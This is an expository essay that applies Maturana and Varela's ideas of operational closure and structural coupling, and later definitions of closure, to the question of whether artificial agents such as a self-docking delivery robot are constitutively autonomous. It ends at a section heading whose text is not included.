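# Operational Closure and Structural Coupling as Criteria for Autonomy in Artificial Agents

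## What the two conditions are and where they come from

Operational closure and structural coupling are two conditions that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela worked out in the 1970s to explain what makes a living thing autonomous. A system is operationally closed when its processes form a network in which each one depends on others and helps keep others going. It is structurally coupled to its environment when the two repeatedly trigger changes in each other over a shared history while the system remains the same kind of system. Both conditions belong to second-order cybernetics, which studies self-regulating systems and also tries to explain the observer's role, including how the observer chooses what counts as the system. Maturana and Varela had living cells in mind, and researchers later began to debate whether robots and software could also meet the conditions.

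### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers who call a machine autonomous usually mean that it has task autonomy, the ability to do a task for long stretches without human help. Second-order cybernetics uses the word to mean constitutive autonomy, in which a system produces and maintains the organization that makes it the system it is. A self-driving car that carries passengers around a city all day has plenty of task autonomy but no constitutive autonomy, because a factory made its parts, a garage replaces them as they wear out, and the operating company decides what counts as a good trip.

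*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is the reverse case. It builds its own membrane, its enzymes and the machinery that makes those enzymes. If that production fails, nothing outside the cell repairs it, and the cell disintegrates. Nobody has given it a task, so it hardly makes sense to ask how long it can work unsupervised.

*Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980), whose central essay dates from 1972, illustrates this contrast with an ordinary car. The processes that produce the car's components are independent of the car's own operation. A self-driving car can preserve its parts by avoiding a crash, but somebody else still made them. The opposite of constitutive autonomy is heteronomy, in which outsiders determine what a system is and what counts as success for it. Even a very capable machine can be entirely heteronomous.

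In organisms, behaviour and self-maintenance depend on each other. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (2015) separates constitutive autonomy from behavioural autonomy and treats each as supporting the other. Behavioural autonomy is roughly an agent's ability to set its own goals and cope with an uncertain environment. A bacterium, for example, has to make proteins to be able to swim, and it has to reach food to keep making them.

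### From feedback to the observer

Cybernetics began in the 1940s with feedback. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Norbert Wiener, who was working on anti-aircraft guns that corrected their own aim, and Arturo Rosenblueth, who was studying tremor in deliberate movements. Both described their subject as a loop that links sensors, effectors and a comparator. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby then built the homeostat, a device that readjusted its own settings until its variables came back within limits. In this first-order cybernetics, the engineer stands outside a system with known inputs and outputs and asks how it regulates itself.

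Heinz von Foerster, who founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958, found this dull and called it "thermostat cybernetics". According to Rubin and colleagues, he was interested in circular causality in a stronger sense, a process that reproduces itself. Maturana and Varela were both visitors at the laboratory.

Maturana had reached a similar view by studying colour vision. In the 1960s he and his colleagues tried to match activity in the retina to the light arriving at the eye. They failed because many physically different arrangements of light produce the same experience of colour, so they compared retinal activity with the colour that the subject reported instead. This meant treating the nervous system as closed, meaning that outside events trigger its activity but the nervous system itself determines what that activity is. In his introduction to the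 book with Varela, Maturana reports that this approach let them generate the observer's whole colour space. He went on to conclude that perception is never the grasping of an external reality, a much bigger claim that the colour work does not establish by itself.

Scholars dispute how much of this was already in Ashby. Rubin and colleagues find the first step towards closure in his 1958 description of systems "open to energy but closed to information and control". Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, object to reading Maturana and Varela through Ashby because the two frameworks rest on different and often incompatible assumptions. The two sides seem to disagree less than this suggests, since Rubin and colleagues also hold that Ashby's version of closure could not explain self-production, which Bich and Arnellos regard as essential.

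The "second order" in the name refers to the observer, who has to distinguish a system from its background before anyone can ask whether it regulates itself. Maturana and Varela treat inputs, outputs and purposes as part of the description that follows from this choice. They give the example of a machine M whose output affects its input through the environment, and point out that anyone who includes that loop is describing a larger machine M′, with the environment as one of its parts.

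Drawing a system's boundary widely can therefore make many things look self-sustaining. The cybernetician Stafford Beer, in his preface to the same book, argued that firms, universities and whole countries meet its criteria for life. One observer may take an AI agent to be the model alone, another may include its memory and tools, and a third may also include the data centre and its staff. Whether the agent counts as self-sustaining may depend on which of these systems the observer means.

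The observer picks a system's boundary, but whether the processes inside it regenerate one another is a question of fact, so autonomy is not a matter of taste. According to Maturana and Varela, a self-producing system maintains its identity independently of its interactions with an observer, whereas a car's identity depends on an observer.

### Organization, structure and self-production

The organization of a system is the set of relations that must hold for it to remain what it is. Its structure is the actual parts and relations that realize the organization at a given time. *E. coli* continually replaces its molecules and makes different enzymes depending on its food, so its structure keeps changing. Its organization, a network of reactions that keeps remaking itself inside a membrane, stays the same. If a detergent dissolves the membrane, the bacterium no longer exists because its organization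 is gone, even though most of its molecules are still in the test tube.

Maturana called this kind of organization autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "production". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. Through their interactions, those components must regenerate the network that produced them, and they must also make it a distinct unit by fixing its boundary. In *E. coli*, enzymes make the lipids of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together to react. Varela, in *The Creative Circle*, describes this as boundary and chemistry specifying each other. If production is interrupted, he adds, the components gradually diffuse back into a molecular soup.

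Persistence alone is not enough. A crystal keeps its form through fixed spatial relations between its parts, and nothing inside it has to be remade.

Maturana and Varela call a machine allopoietic, the opposite of autopoietic, when it produces something other than itself, as a car produces transport and a loom produces cloth. They define autonomy as "the condition of subordinating all changes to the maintenance of the organization". They deny that an allopoietic machine is autonomous because changes to it are subordinated to its product, and are acceptable as long as the machine keeps making that product.

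A system can be useful to somebody else and still meet the conditions. Drug companies grow modified *E. coli* to make insulin, and a plant manager can reasonably treat the bacteria as components with sugar as input and insulin as output. Maturana and Varela say that an autopoietic system can serve as an allopoietic part of a larger one "without any alteration in its autopoietic organization". Varela later treated the two descriptions as complementary, according to Whitaker's (2003) glossary of the theory, *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*. Likewise, an artificial agent doesn't fail the conditions merely because it works for its users, but it does fail if a description that leaves out the users reveals no self-maintaining network.

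### Perturbation and structural determinism

When lactose is added to a culture of *E. coli* that has run out of glucose, the cells start making the enzymes that break lactose down. A strain that lacks the genes for these enzymes does not make them. The sugar is the same in both cases, so it alone cannot determine the response.

This is structural determinism, the principle that what a system does at any moment depends on its own structure at that moment. An outside event can trigger a change, but the system's structure determines which change occurs. Maturana and Varela call such an event a perturbation, and they even say that autopoietic systems have no inputs or outputs, only perturbations and the internal changes that compensate for them. A system can't compensate for every perturbation. Boiling water, for example, triggers changes in *E. coli* that kill the cell.

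Structural determinism holds for machines as well as cells, so it cannot distinguish between them. What a laptop does when someone presses a key also depends on the laptop's structure. Maturana and Varela add that in living systems the changes are always subordinate to maintaining the system's organization. The bacterium's new enzymes help sustain the network that made them, whereas the laptop's response to the key does nothing to produce the laptop.

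### Operational closure

Autopoiesis concerns the production of physical components, which suits cells but is narrow as an account of autonomy in general. Varela therefore defined a wider class of autonomous systems in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979). The processes of such a system must meet two requirements, which Whitaker quotes from the book. They must form a network in which they "recursively depend on each other" both to arise and to keep running, and they must make the system a recognizable unit in the domain where the processes exist. The definition does not require the processes to be chemical or to manufacture parts. The class includes every autopoietic system and may include others.

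Varela originally called the condition "organizational closure." He and Maturana later used "operational closure" instead, although *Embodied cognition and circular causality* keeps the older phrase for closed systems that also produce or construct themselves. Later authors have proposed several competing, stricter definitions.

The condition can be described in terms of enabling relations. Process A enables process B if B would stop, or could not occur, without A. In *E. coli*, protein synthesis enables lipid synthesis by supplying the enzymes. Lipid synthesis enables the upkeep of the membrane, and the membrane enables protein synthesis by holding the ingredients together. Each of these processes therefore depends on the others and, through them, on itself.

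Closure is a claim about how a system's processes depend on one another, although readers often take it to mean isolation. A closed network can still depend on supplies from outside. A bacterium takes in sugar and releases waste and heat, and it would starve if sealed off. The book's drawing of a cell as a closed network of production includes arrows that cross the boundary, which, according to the caption, stand for the system's necessary material openness.

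A feedback loop alone is not closure. When a thermostat switches on a heater, the heater warms the room, which changes the thermostat's reading and switches the heater off. The influence is circular, but if the heater breaks, the thermostat still measures the temperature of the cold room just as well. The heater changes the reading but does not enable the measuring, and no process in the loop makes or repairs the thermostat. Rubin and colleagues complain that writers regularly confuse closure with feedback and with recursive algorithms. A program that calls itself is circular in one respect, but the calls do not keep the computer running.

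### Structural coupling

A system is structurally coupled to its environment when each repeatedly triggers structural changes in the other over a history of interactions, while the system's organization stays intact. For example, *E. coli* in the gut responds to its surroundings and also changes them by using up sugars and releasing acids. The altered surroundings then trigger further changes in the bacterium. If the bacterium's organization fails, the coupling ends because there is no longer a system to be coupled.

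Maturana's introduction describes system and environment as operating independently in each encounter. Neither determines the other's next state, but each "selects" a path of change in the other, in the sense that a different sequence of triggers would have led to a different structure. To an onlooker, the bacterium seems to have acquired information about its surroundings. Maturana and Varela would say that its structure has followed that of the medium because the cells whose structure did not follow disintegrated.

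A system can be closed and coupled at once because coupling changes its structure, while closure is a feature of its organization, which survives the changes. When *E. coli* switches to lactose, outside events alter which enzymes it contains, but the network still produces the new enzymes, and they still help to sustain it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whom Rubin and colleagues quote, made much the same point in 1967 when he wrote that an organism's closure and its exchanges with the outside are "not on the same plane".

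Coupling is a much easier condition to meet than closure. Maturana states that it is "not peculiar to living systems" and occurs wherever a system that can change its structure interacts repeatedly without losing its organization. A leather boot and the foot inside it seem to qualify, since the leather stretches and the skin hardens while the boot remains a boot. So evidence that a machine and its users have shaped each other over time, however good, cannot establish constitutive autonomy, and the case for it must rest mostly on closure.

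### What a reader has to settle

Anyone assessing a particular artificial agent has to establish where its boundary is, which processes inside that boundary enable which others, and whether its structure changes through its interactions while its organization stays the same. Most of today's machines probably lack operational closure, for the same reasons the car does, but showing this requires examining the dependencies among their processes.

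Maturana and Varela had no objection in principle to the idea that an artificial agent could meet the conditions. They regarded living systems as machines, and called the fear that life would lose its wonder if people could design it "nonsense". They also claimed that every physical autopoietic system is alive, so on their account an engineer who built one would have made a living thing. Varela's wider class allows for an autonomous system that isn't alive. Rubin and colleagues, however, argue that no purely algorithmic description captures closure, which would count against software in particular.

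By Maturana and Varela's definition, an agent that does not maintain its own organization is not autonomous, but a definition cannot show that a machine that does its work well lacks anything important. The usual answer is that closure gives a system a point of view and goals of its own. In 1972, however, Maturana and Varela described living systems as "purposeless" and put purpose entirely in the observer's description. Varela (1997) argued instead that closure produces an identity, that this identity gives the organism a reference point from which things matter to it, and that organisms are for that reason "not heteronomously directed". The argument that a system without closure has no real goals depends on Varela's later claim, which requires more defence than the definitions provide.

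## Choosing which kind of closure to test for

A machine can meet one definition of closure and fail another. Suppose two small programs run on the same server, and each restarts the other whenever it crashes. Over a month with many crashes, neither would still be running without the other. The pair meets a definition of closure that only requires the parts to keep each other running, but fails one that also requires them to make the processor and memory they run on.

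Rubin and colleagues list eight notions of closure that researchers have proposed since the 1950s and sort them by several criteria. Three of these matter most for machines. The first is what is closed: information for Ashby, operations for Maturana, constraints for the philosopher Matteo Mossio, and efficient causes for the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. (An efficient cause, in Aristotle's terms, is whatever makes a thing, as a potter makes a pot.) The second is what returns to itself, which may be a signal, an operation or a causal role. The third is whether closure can exist in an abstract logical system or only in a material one such as a cell. Only signals and operations pass between the two programs, so someone who thinks that efficient causes must be closed will reject the pair at once.

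This classification isn't neutral, because Rubin and colleagues also argue that closure is best understood as a circle of efficient causes, a view close to Rosen's. They deny, for instance, that catalytic closure is true closure. In catalytic closure, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed, every molecule in a set either arrives as food or comes from a reaction that some molecule in the set speeds up. A catalyst can therefore arrive as food, which Rosen would not allow. Rubin and colleagues' table also puts Maturana and Varela with Rosen under "non-computable", although their text attributes to Maturana and Varela the weaker claim that computation doesn't explain life and mind.

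### Operations and enabling relations

*E. coli* with lactose as its only food is a good test case for the definitions. The enzyme lactase speeds up the splitting of lactose. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, build lactase from a messenger RNA, a working copy of the gene. Splitting the sugar supplies energy and carbon for making more protein.

Sugar-splitting and protein synthesis meet the first requirement of Varela's 1979 definition, mutual dependence, but do not by themselves meet the second, forming a recognizable unit. Biochemists can burst bacteria and run protein synthesis for hours in the resulting mixture, where nothing marks the reactions off as a unit. If the processes also include upkeep of the membrane, the network does form a unit. The two programs have trouble with mutual dependence, which has to cover keeping a process running as well as starting it. Each program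 can start the other, but the operating system keeps them running.

This definition is weak because it barely specifies which dependencies count. Rubin and colleagues report that in 1978 Varela and the computer scientist Joseph Goguen wrote that "every system-whole is organizationally closed", and a condition that every whole meets can't distinguish one whole from another. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) similarly object that the theory of autopoiesis does not specify which constituents take part in closure or at what level of description, so closure might be no different from any other circular chain of events.

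Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson offered a more precise version in 2014. Both belong to the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that Varela and colleagues began and that grounds mind in self-maintaining activity. *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (Hirota, Saigo and Taguchi, 2023) restates Di Paolo and Thompson's condition as the requirement that every process in the system depend on at least one other process in the system and enable at least one other.

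When lactose is the cell's only sugar, splitting lactose and making proteins enable each other. If the broth also contains glucose, the cell can manage without lactase, and splitting lactose no longer enables protein synthesis. The cell remains closed through its other processes, but this reaction is no longer part of the closed network. A finding of closure therefore holds only for the stated conditions. Di Paolo and Thompson accept that the observer chooses which processes to list, but they do not accept that this choice determines whether the dependencies form a loop.

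Many things meet this condition. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and water evaporating from the sea forms the clouds that bring rain. Each process would eventually stop without the others, so the water cycle seems to pass. The two programs also seem to pass over a month, though not over a second. Even two unrelated loops pass if somebody lists them together, because every process has a partner. Di Paolo and Thompson add precariousness, the condition that the processes would run down if the network stopped sustaining them, but the water cycle seems to meet that too, since rivers run dry without rain.

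Hirota and colleagues worry that enabling relations are so abstract that readers picture the processes as modules in a computer diagram. They suggest describing closure as a monoid, a collection of operations in which any two combine to give another in the collection, and one changes nothing. A monoid captures how something can keep varying and still remain itself. But the turns of a clock hand also form a monoid, so a tester still has to check that the operations enable one another.

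### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio try to exclude cases like the water cycle by separating processes from constraints. A process changes, consumes or produces things. A constraint steers a process and comes through it unchanged. More exactly, if a process turns A into B, then C is a constraint on that process at a time scale τ when two conditions hold at that same scale:

- The process goes differently, as far as B is concerned, under the influence of C than without it.
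- The aspects of C that make this difference stay the same while the process takes place.

Lactase meets both conditions on the time scale at which the cell digests a quantity of lactose. The enzyme makes the lactose split much faster and is unchanged at the end. On a shorter time scale, the enzyme changes as it binds the lactose, and on a longer one it decays. Lactose is not a constraint on this reaction because the reaction uses it up.

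Constraints decay, so something has to replace or repair them. Constraint C₁ depends on constraint C₂ if C₂, at its own time scale, constrains a process that produces the aspects of C₁ it needs to act as a constraint. For example, lactase depends on ribosomes and messenger RNA because both constrain its production without being used up. The dependence is direct if no later process contributes to those aspects.

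A set of constraints is closed when each member depends directly on another member and helps, directly or indirectly, to generate another member. Montévil and Mossio call the closure strict if the set also cannot be split into two closed sets. This condition excludes sets made up of unrelated loops.

Lactase and ribosomes alone don't pass. Lactase depends directly on ribosomes, but ribosomes depend on lactase for energy and carbon only indirectly, because many steps lie between splitting a sugar and finishing a ribosome. The set therefore needs something that supports ribosomes directly. The proteins that help assemble ribosomes can do this, and ribosomes make those proteins, so lactase, ribosomes and assembly proteins together form a closed set. If the bacterium has been modified to make insulin, the insulin falls outside the set because it does nothing to maintain the cell. The steel tank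 in which the bacteria grow also falls outside, because the bacteria do nothing to maintain it.

This definition builds on Kauffman's idea of a work-constraint cycle, which *Life as Plasmas* (2026) also treats as the starting point for closure of constraints. An engine's cylinder channels expanding gas so that it does work, but that work does not build the cylinder. In a cell, some of the work rebuilds the structures that channel the energy. According to Montévil and Mossio, the water cycle does not have closure of constraints because clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another without constraining one another, while the ground and the sun are external conditions. The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, since a river also carves the bed that channels it.

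A closed set must also span different time scales. Each constraint works at one scale and is made at another, and the second is the scale at which its maker works. Around a loop, the differences between the two scales must add up to zero, so if one constraint works faster than it is made, another must work more slowly than it is made. Lactase, for example, splits a sugar molecule in about a millisecond, but a ribosome needs about a minute to build the enzyme. For the opposite case, Montévil and Mossio give alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that helps mineralize bone. The body makes the enzyme faster than the bone can form. A computer's processor switches in less than a nanosecond, but a factory needs weeks or months to make it, and nothing in the computer completes the loop.

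The two programs are harder to judge by this definition than by the others. The server's circuitry channels the current, and neither program makes that circuitry. But a running program could itself count as a constraint, because it steers the processor without changing, and the hardware could count as an external condition, like the steel tank. Montévil and Mossio don't settle this. They say that a closed system need not be an organism, and they leave open whether some non-biological natural systems are closed. They also point out that a computer's components, unlike an organism's, don't disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart.

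Their distinction between direct and indirect dependence is useful for deciding where an agent ends. They imagine a group in which some people hunt and others cook. The members depend on each other, but other processes come between hunting and maintaining anyone's body, so the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect and the group is not strictly closed. By the same reasoning, a server and the technicians who live off its earnings would not form one strictly closed system, even though each in some sense keeps the other going.

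### Closure to efficient causation

Rosen's condition is the strictest of the four. In *Life Itself* (1991), which Montévil and Mossio quote, he held that all organisms, and no other material systems, are "closed to efficient causation". If f turns A into B, then A is the material cause of B and f is the efficient cause. A system is closed to efficient causation when it produces every efficient cause that acts inside it, though material causes such as food may come from outside.

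Lactase splits lactose, but something has to make lactase, something else has to make the maker of lactase, and so on without end. Rosen's model of an organism, the (M,R)-system (for metabolism and repair), ends this regress with a further function, the replication map, which the system also produces for itself. According to Rubin and colleagues, this function is not a part that anyone could physically isolate. Roughly speaking, the regress ends in *E. coli* because the makers make one another. Ribosomes, which consist of protein and RNA, make lactase. They also make their own proteins and the enzyme that copies their RNA from the genes.

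Montévil and Mossio regard their account as consistent with Rosen's and treat constraints as efficient causes at a given time scale. In practice, Rosen's condition is stricter because the system must produce every efficient cause inside it, whereas a closed set of constraints can depend on other constraints that it does not produce, as the bacteria depend on the tank.

Vitamin B12 shows why Rosen's criterion is hard to apply. Two human enzymes need it to work, and the human body can't make it. If the vitamin counts as a maker, then people are not closed to efficient causation and, by this criterion, are not organisms. A defender could answer that the whole enzyme is the maker and that the vitamin is only material the body builds into it. This seems reasonable, but it requires a decision about what counts as a maker, and Montévil and Mossio find Rosen too abstract on this point, since he gives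 little guidance on identifying efficient causes in a real system.

The two programs clearly fail Rosen's condition, because the processor carries out each restart and nothing on the server makes processors. Rosen would count a machine that did make all its own makers as an organism, so under his condition no system can be closed but not alive. He also thought the condition excludes anything a computer can fully simulate, which is a separate and disputed claim.

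### Closure of habits

In *Autonomy and Enactivism* (2017), the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran applies closure to behaviour rather than the body. He develops the idea of sensorimotor autonomy, in which the self-sustaining network consists of habits, or stable patterns of sensing and acting. A habit depends on its own exercise, because practising it strengthens whatever makes the person or animal likely to do it again. Habits can also support one another. Someone who runs every morning gets tired early, goes to bed early and wakes in time to run. If an injury stops the running for a few months, the person may also stop going to bed early.

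Sensorimotor closure requires such a web of habits to sustain itself by being acted out. It does not require closure among metabolic components such as lactase and ribosomes, which makes it the version most open to robots. A robot's motors and batteries can come from a factory, but its habits must fade without use and keep one another in use. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner fails because its cleaning routine stays in memory whether or not it ever runs again. The two programs also fail because they have no senses or movements.

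An engineer could make a robot's habits fade by adding a rule that erases any it hasn't used for a week. The habits would then depend on being exercised, but only because the engineer chose to make them fragile. Whether that is enough depends on what the closure is supposed to show. A robot might maintain its own way of behaving, which is a form of autonomy, and still play no part in producing or repairing its body. Calling such a robot closed would be misleading without saying that this applies only to its habits.

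### A weaker or a stronger test

A weaker definition is attractive mainly because it leaves open whether a non-living system can qualify. Varela wanted a concept that could cover nervous and immune systems as well as cells, and a researcher who begins with Rosen's condition has ruled out non-living systems before looking at any. Weaker conditions are also easier to check. Montévil and Mossio admit that even for organisms, researchers usually lack a complete list of the mutually dependent constraints. They therefore recommend attributing closure to the largest closed system in the available description, so a later discovery can move the boundary.

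But passing a weak test means little if the water cycle passes too. Closure of constraints seems the best main test of whether a machine is constitutively autonomous, because it requires the system to maintain the constraints that steer its activity but does not require it to be alive. The enabling-relation test is still worth doing first, because if it finds no loop of dependencies, a closed set of constraints is very unlikely. Constraints that maintain one another imply maintenance processes that enable one another. Sensorimotor closure is a separate test of behaviour, and a robot could pass it while failing all the others.

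Closure is a relation among parts and processes, so examining a single component cannot reveal it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats closure as a hypothesis about a declared target, with a stated boundary and time window. Investigators test this hypothesis by separating constraints from faster processes, mapping the dependencies, and disturbing the candidate constraints one at a time. They must also control for general damage. Unplugging a server, for example, stops every program on it, whether or not the programs depend on one another.

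| Definition | What must be closed | Evidence that would show it | Room for a non-living system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varela's closure of operations | Processes that depend on one another to arise and to keep running, and that form a recognizable unit | Mutual dependence among the processes, and something that marks them off as a unit | Yes |
| Di Paolo and Thompson's enabling relations | Processes, each of which depends on another in the system and enables another | Stopping one process stops those it is said to enable, under stated conditions | Yes, and perhaps too much: the water cycle seems to pass |
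| Montévil and Mossio's closure of constraints | Things that steer processes without being used up, and that maintain one another | Each candidate stays unchanged at its working time scale, and decays or goes unreplaced when its supporters fail | Left open, though a closed system need not be an organism |
| Rosen's closure to efficient causation | Every maker at work inside the system | A full list of makers, each traced to production inside the system | No: anything that meets it is an organism |
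| Barandiaran's sensorimotor closure | A web of habits that keep one another in use | Blocking one habit weakens the others, and unused habits fade | Yes, including robots with factory-made bodies |

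## Mapping a system's dependencies and testing for closure

Suppose a university runs a small delivery robot that carries parcels around its campus and drives itself to a charging station when its battery gets low. The robot clearly does something to keep itself going. To find out whether this amounts to closure, an investigator can work through five steps:

1. Fix the time scale and the level of description.
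2. List the processes.
3. Draw an arrow from one process to another wherever the first enables the second.
4. Find the loops that the arrows form.
5. Ask what would happen to each process if the rest of the network stopped supporting it.

The first four steps produce a map of dependencies. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (Brown and Vittadello, 2025) gives exact rules for drawing one. Brown and Vittadello wrote the rules for living systems, but they count any organized sequence of physical or chemical changes as a process, so the rules also cover robots. The fifth step tests for precariousness.

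### Mapping the robot

The time scale determines which dependencies appear. Over a minute, nothing in the robot depends on docking, because the battery lasts all day. Over ten years, everything depends on the technicians who replace worn parts. A week is a sensible period for testing whether the robot sustains its own activity.

The pattern of dependencies also has to stay much the same during the chosen period. According to *Modeling non-dual awareness via constraint closure*, claims about closed processes usually assume this. The assumption is mostly harmless for metabolism but riskier for brains, which keep regrouping their activity. It is safe for a robot studied over a week in which its wiring and software don't change. An agent that rewrote its own software every day might need a new map each time.

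This example describes whole activities, such as driving, rather than the switching of single transistors. At this level, the list has five candidates: the battery holds a charge, the motor turns the wheels, the computer steers, the robot docks at the station, and the robot delivers parcels. The investigator should also write down the background conditions, which here are that the station has electricity and that nobody carries the robot or changes its battery.

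An arrow from one process to another requires two checks. The second process would not be happening if the first had not happened, and the two must physically interact during some stretch of time. Brown and Vittadello call a dependency "direct" if it passes both checks. A tree that drops a seed enables a seedling to sprout after the next rain, but by then the tree is no longer dropping the seed, so the dependency is indirect. Brown and Vittadello draw arrows only for direct dependencies because they expect these to reveal more about how living systems are organized, though they don't argue for this.

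The second check affects how the investigator should describe the battery's process. "Charging", meaning current flowing in at the station, happens at night and never overlaps with the day's driving, whereas "holding a charge" continues day and night and so interacts with both the station and the motor.

The result of the first check depends on the stated conditions, as it did for lactase when glucose was available. The battery's charge depends on docking only because nobody replaces the battery. If staff put in a fresh one every evening, the arrow from docking to battery charge would disappear, and the loop would no longer be closed.

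The robot has five arrows that matter:

| Process | What it enables | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery holds a charge | Motor turns the wheels | The motor has no current |
| Battery holds a charge | Computer steers | The computer shuts down |
| Motor turns the wheels | Robot docks | The robot can't reach the station |
| Computer steers | Robot docks | The robot can't find the station |
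| Robot docks | Battery holds a charge | The battery runs flat within a day or so |

These arrows join four processes in a loop. Delivering parcels is outside the loop, because it depends on the motor and the computer but nothing in the robot depends on it. A robot with no parcels would go on driving and charging, so the job the university bought it to do is not part of what keeps it going. The university would presumably get rid of a robot that delivered nothing, but that dependency runs through people outside the boundary. The electricity supply is also outside the loop, because the robot needs it but does nothing to produce it.

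The investigator finds the loops by starting at any process and following the arrows until a process repeats. One loop runs from the battery to the motor to docking and back to the battery. The other goes through the computer instead of the motor. Each of the four processes depends on another and enables another, so the robot meets Di Paolo and Thompson's condition for operational closure.

Brown and Vittadello prove that any network that meets this condition must contain a loop. Every process in such a network has an arrow coming in, so tracing the arrows backwards never leads to a dead end. Because the list of processes is finite, the path must eventually return to a process already visited.

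They also define a network as strictly closed if it is closed and contains no smaller closed network, and they prove that only a single loop qualifies. The robot's four processes aren't strictly closed, because the battery, motor and docking already form a loop without the computer. But those three processes could not keep going by themselves, because the robot needs its computer to find the station. An arrow from the motor to docking means that docking needs the motor, but the motor may not be enough. Single loops are useful for locating closure, but they can leave out processes the system needs.

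### The same maps for theories of life

Brown and Vittadello applied their method to three theories of how living things sustain themselves. Autopoiesis gives the simplest map. Food diffuses into the cell and enables its metabolism, and metabolism and the upkeep of the boundary enable each other. Food diffusion is outside the closed network here because nothing in the cell enables it. Many real cells, however, make proteins that carry nutrients through the membrane. Metabolism then enables transport, which enables metabolism, so transport joins the closed network. Like these cells, the robot does something to obtain its energy.

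The second theory comes from the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, who reworked Rosen's account of organisms in terms of real cell chemistry. He divides the cell's activity into making molecules, assembling them into working structures, and maintaining suitable salt levels and other conditions inside the cell. Making molecules and assembling them enable each other, as do assembling them and maintaining the cell's internal conditions.

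This map and the autopoietic one do not translate directly into each other because they group the processes differently. Protein folding, for example, belongs to metabolism in the autopoietic map and to assembly in Hofmeyr's. Brown and Vittadello therefore drew a finer map with five processes: nutrient transport, ion transport, membrane maintenance, protein folding, and the chemistry that makes the molecules. Every loop in the finer map has a counterpart in each of the coarser maps, and vice versa. Brown and Vittadello conclude that the two theories describe the same self-sustaining processes from different perspectives.

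If two engineers draw different maps of the same robot, they may be able to settle the dispute by listing its processes more finely and checking whether both sets of loops remain. If both do, the engineers disagree only about how to group the processes. For example, "docking" can be split into finding the station, lining up with it and touching its contacts. The robot's loops remain because these finer processes still connect the motor and computer to the battery.

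The third case is less reassuring because the result depends on how the reactions are grouped. Brown and Vittadello mapped a three-reaction autocatalytic set, the kind of network behind Kauffman's catalytic closure, assuming that its products break down almost at once. With the reactions listed separately, reaction 1 enables reaction 2 and reaction 2 enables reaction 3, so there is no loop. If reactions 1 and 3 count as a single process, that process and reaction 2 enable each other, forming a loop.

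Brown and Vittadello conclude that closure depends partly on perspective, and they regard this as an advantage because it draws attention to different ways of analysing a system. For someone testing a machine, it seems more like a reason for caution, because grouping reactions 1 and 3 does not make reaction 3 contribute to reaction 1. Brown and Vittadello's framework offers a safeguard by distinguishing translations between maps in which every loop in the coarse map matches a loop in the fine one. A loop without a match probably comes from the grouping.

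They acknowledge other limits of the method. The maps are static, so they can't show a system developing or evolving, and they don't distinguish living systems from non-living ones. Candles, tornadoes and the water cycle all have closed processes. In a candle, the flame melts the wax, the wick draws it up, and the wax feeds the flame.

### The robot's activities and its parts

Testing the robot for closure of constraints requires a different list, made up of the things that steer its activities without being used up. The robot does not make these things, just as a candle flame does not make its wick. The copper windings in the motor turn electric current into motion and are practically unchanged after a delivery. The chips direct the steering, and the charging station controls the flow of current into the battery. The charge does not belong on this list because driving uses it up.

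The robot's chips, windings and charging station wear out over the years, and technicians replace them with factory-made ones. Nothing the robot does produces or repairs these parts, so they are outside its closed loop, even though each arrow in the loop depends on them. The robot therefore meets the test for a closed loop of activities but not the test for closure of constraints.

The battery is a partial exception. Lithium-ion cells deteriorate if they stay flat for too long, so the robot protects its battery by docking in time. But the chips and windings stay intact without a charge, so protecting the battery does not create a set of parts that maintain one another.

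Virenque and Mossio (2023), in *What is Agency?*, distinguish living beings from artifacts and machines by the way the whole and its parts determine each other. In the robot, this determination mostly runs one way, but that does not rule out building a robot that makes and replaces its own parts.

The first result still has some value, because a robot that docks by itself depends less on people than one that waits for somebody to plug it in, and the map shows where the difference lies. Brown and Vittadello also point out that constraints are themselves processes on longer time scales, which makes closure of constraints a special case of closure of processes. A system with no loop among its processes at any time scale therefore could not have closed constraints.

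### Two loops joined by a one-way chain

Suppose the robot brings sugar to a tank of yeast every day. The delivery enables the yeast's metabolism, and the yeast's metabolism and the upkeep of its membranes enable each other. The map now has seven processes: the robot's original four, the sugar delivery and the two in the yeast. Each depends on another process in the list and enables another, so the robot and the yeast form a single closed system by the simple test of one arrow in and one arrow out.

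They don't sustain each other, since the robot would carry on as before if the laboratory threw out the yeast. Brown and Vittadello prove that the simple test has this weakness. A connected network passes if and only if each process is in a loop or, like the sugar delivery, on a one-way path from one loop to another.

A better test requires a path of arrows from every process to every other. Mathematicians call such a network strongly connected. To check for this by hand, an investigator can pick any process, mark everything its arrows eventually lead to, then trace the arrows backwards from the same process. The network passes if both searches reach every process. The robot's four processes pass. The seven processes fail because no path leads from the yeast back to the robot. Their map splits into the robot's loop, the yeast's loop and a delivery that belongs to neither.

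The stronger test also fits Varela's requirement of mutual dependence better. *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* takes this requirement to mean that each process enables the other processes and results from them. The yeast's metabolism has no effect on the robot's battery, so it can't fit that description.

Strong connection also makes the map easier to check by experiment. If every arrow is genuine, stopping any process must eventually stop all the others. If an engineer covers the charging contacts, for example, the robot can't draw current, the battery runs flat, and the motor and computer stop. If one of them kept going, the map would be wrong.

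The word "eventually" matters because stores can hide a dependency, so the experiment has to last longer than the stores do. In their chemical example, Brown and Vittadello note that a reaction may continue for some time on a stockpile after the reaction that supplied the stockpile has stopped. Similarly, an investigator who covered the robot's contacts and watched for only an hour would wrongly conclude that it didn't need to dock.

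### Precariousness and the glider

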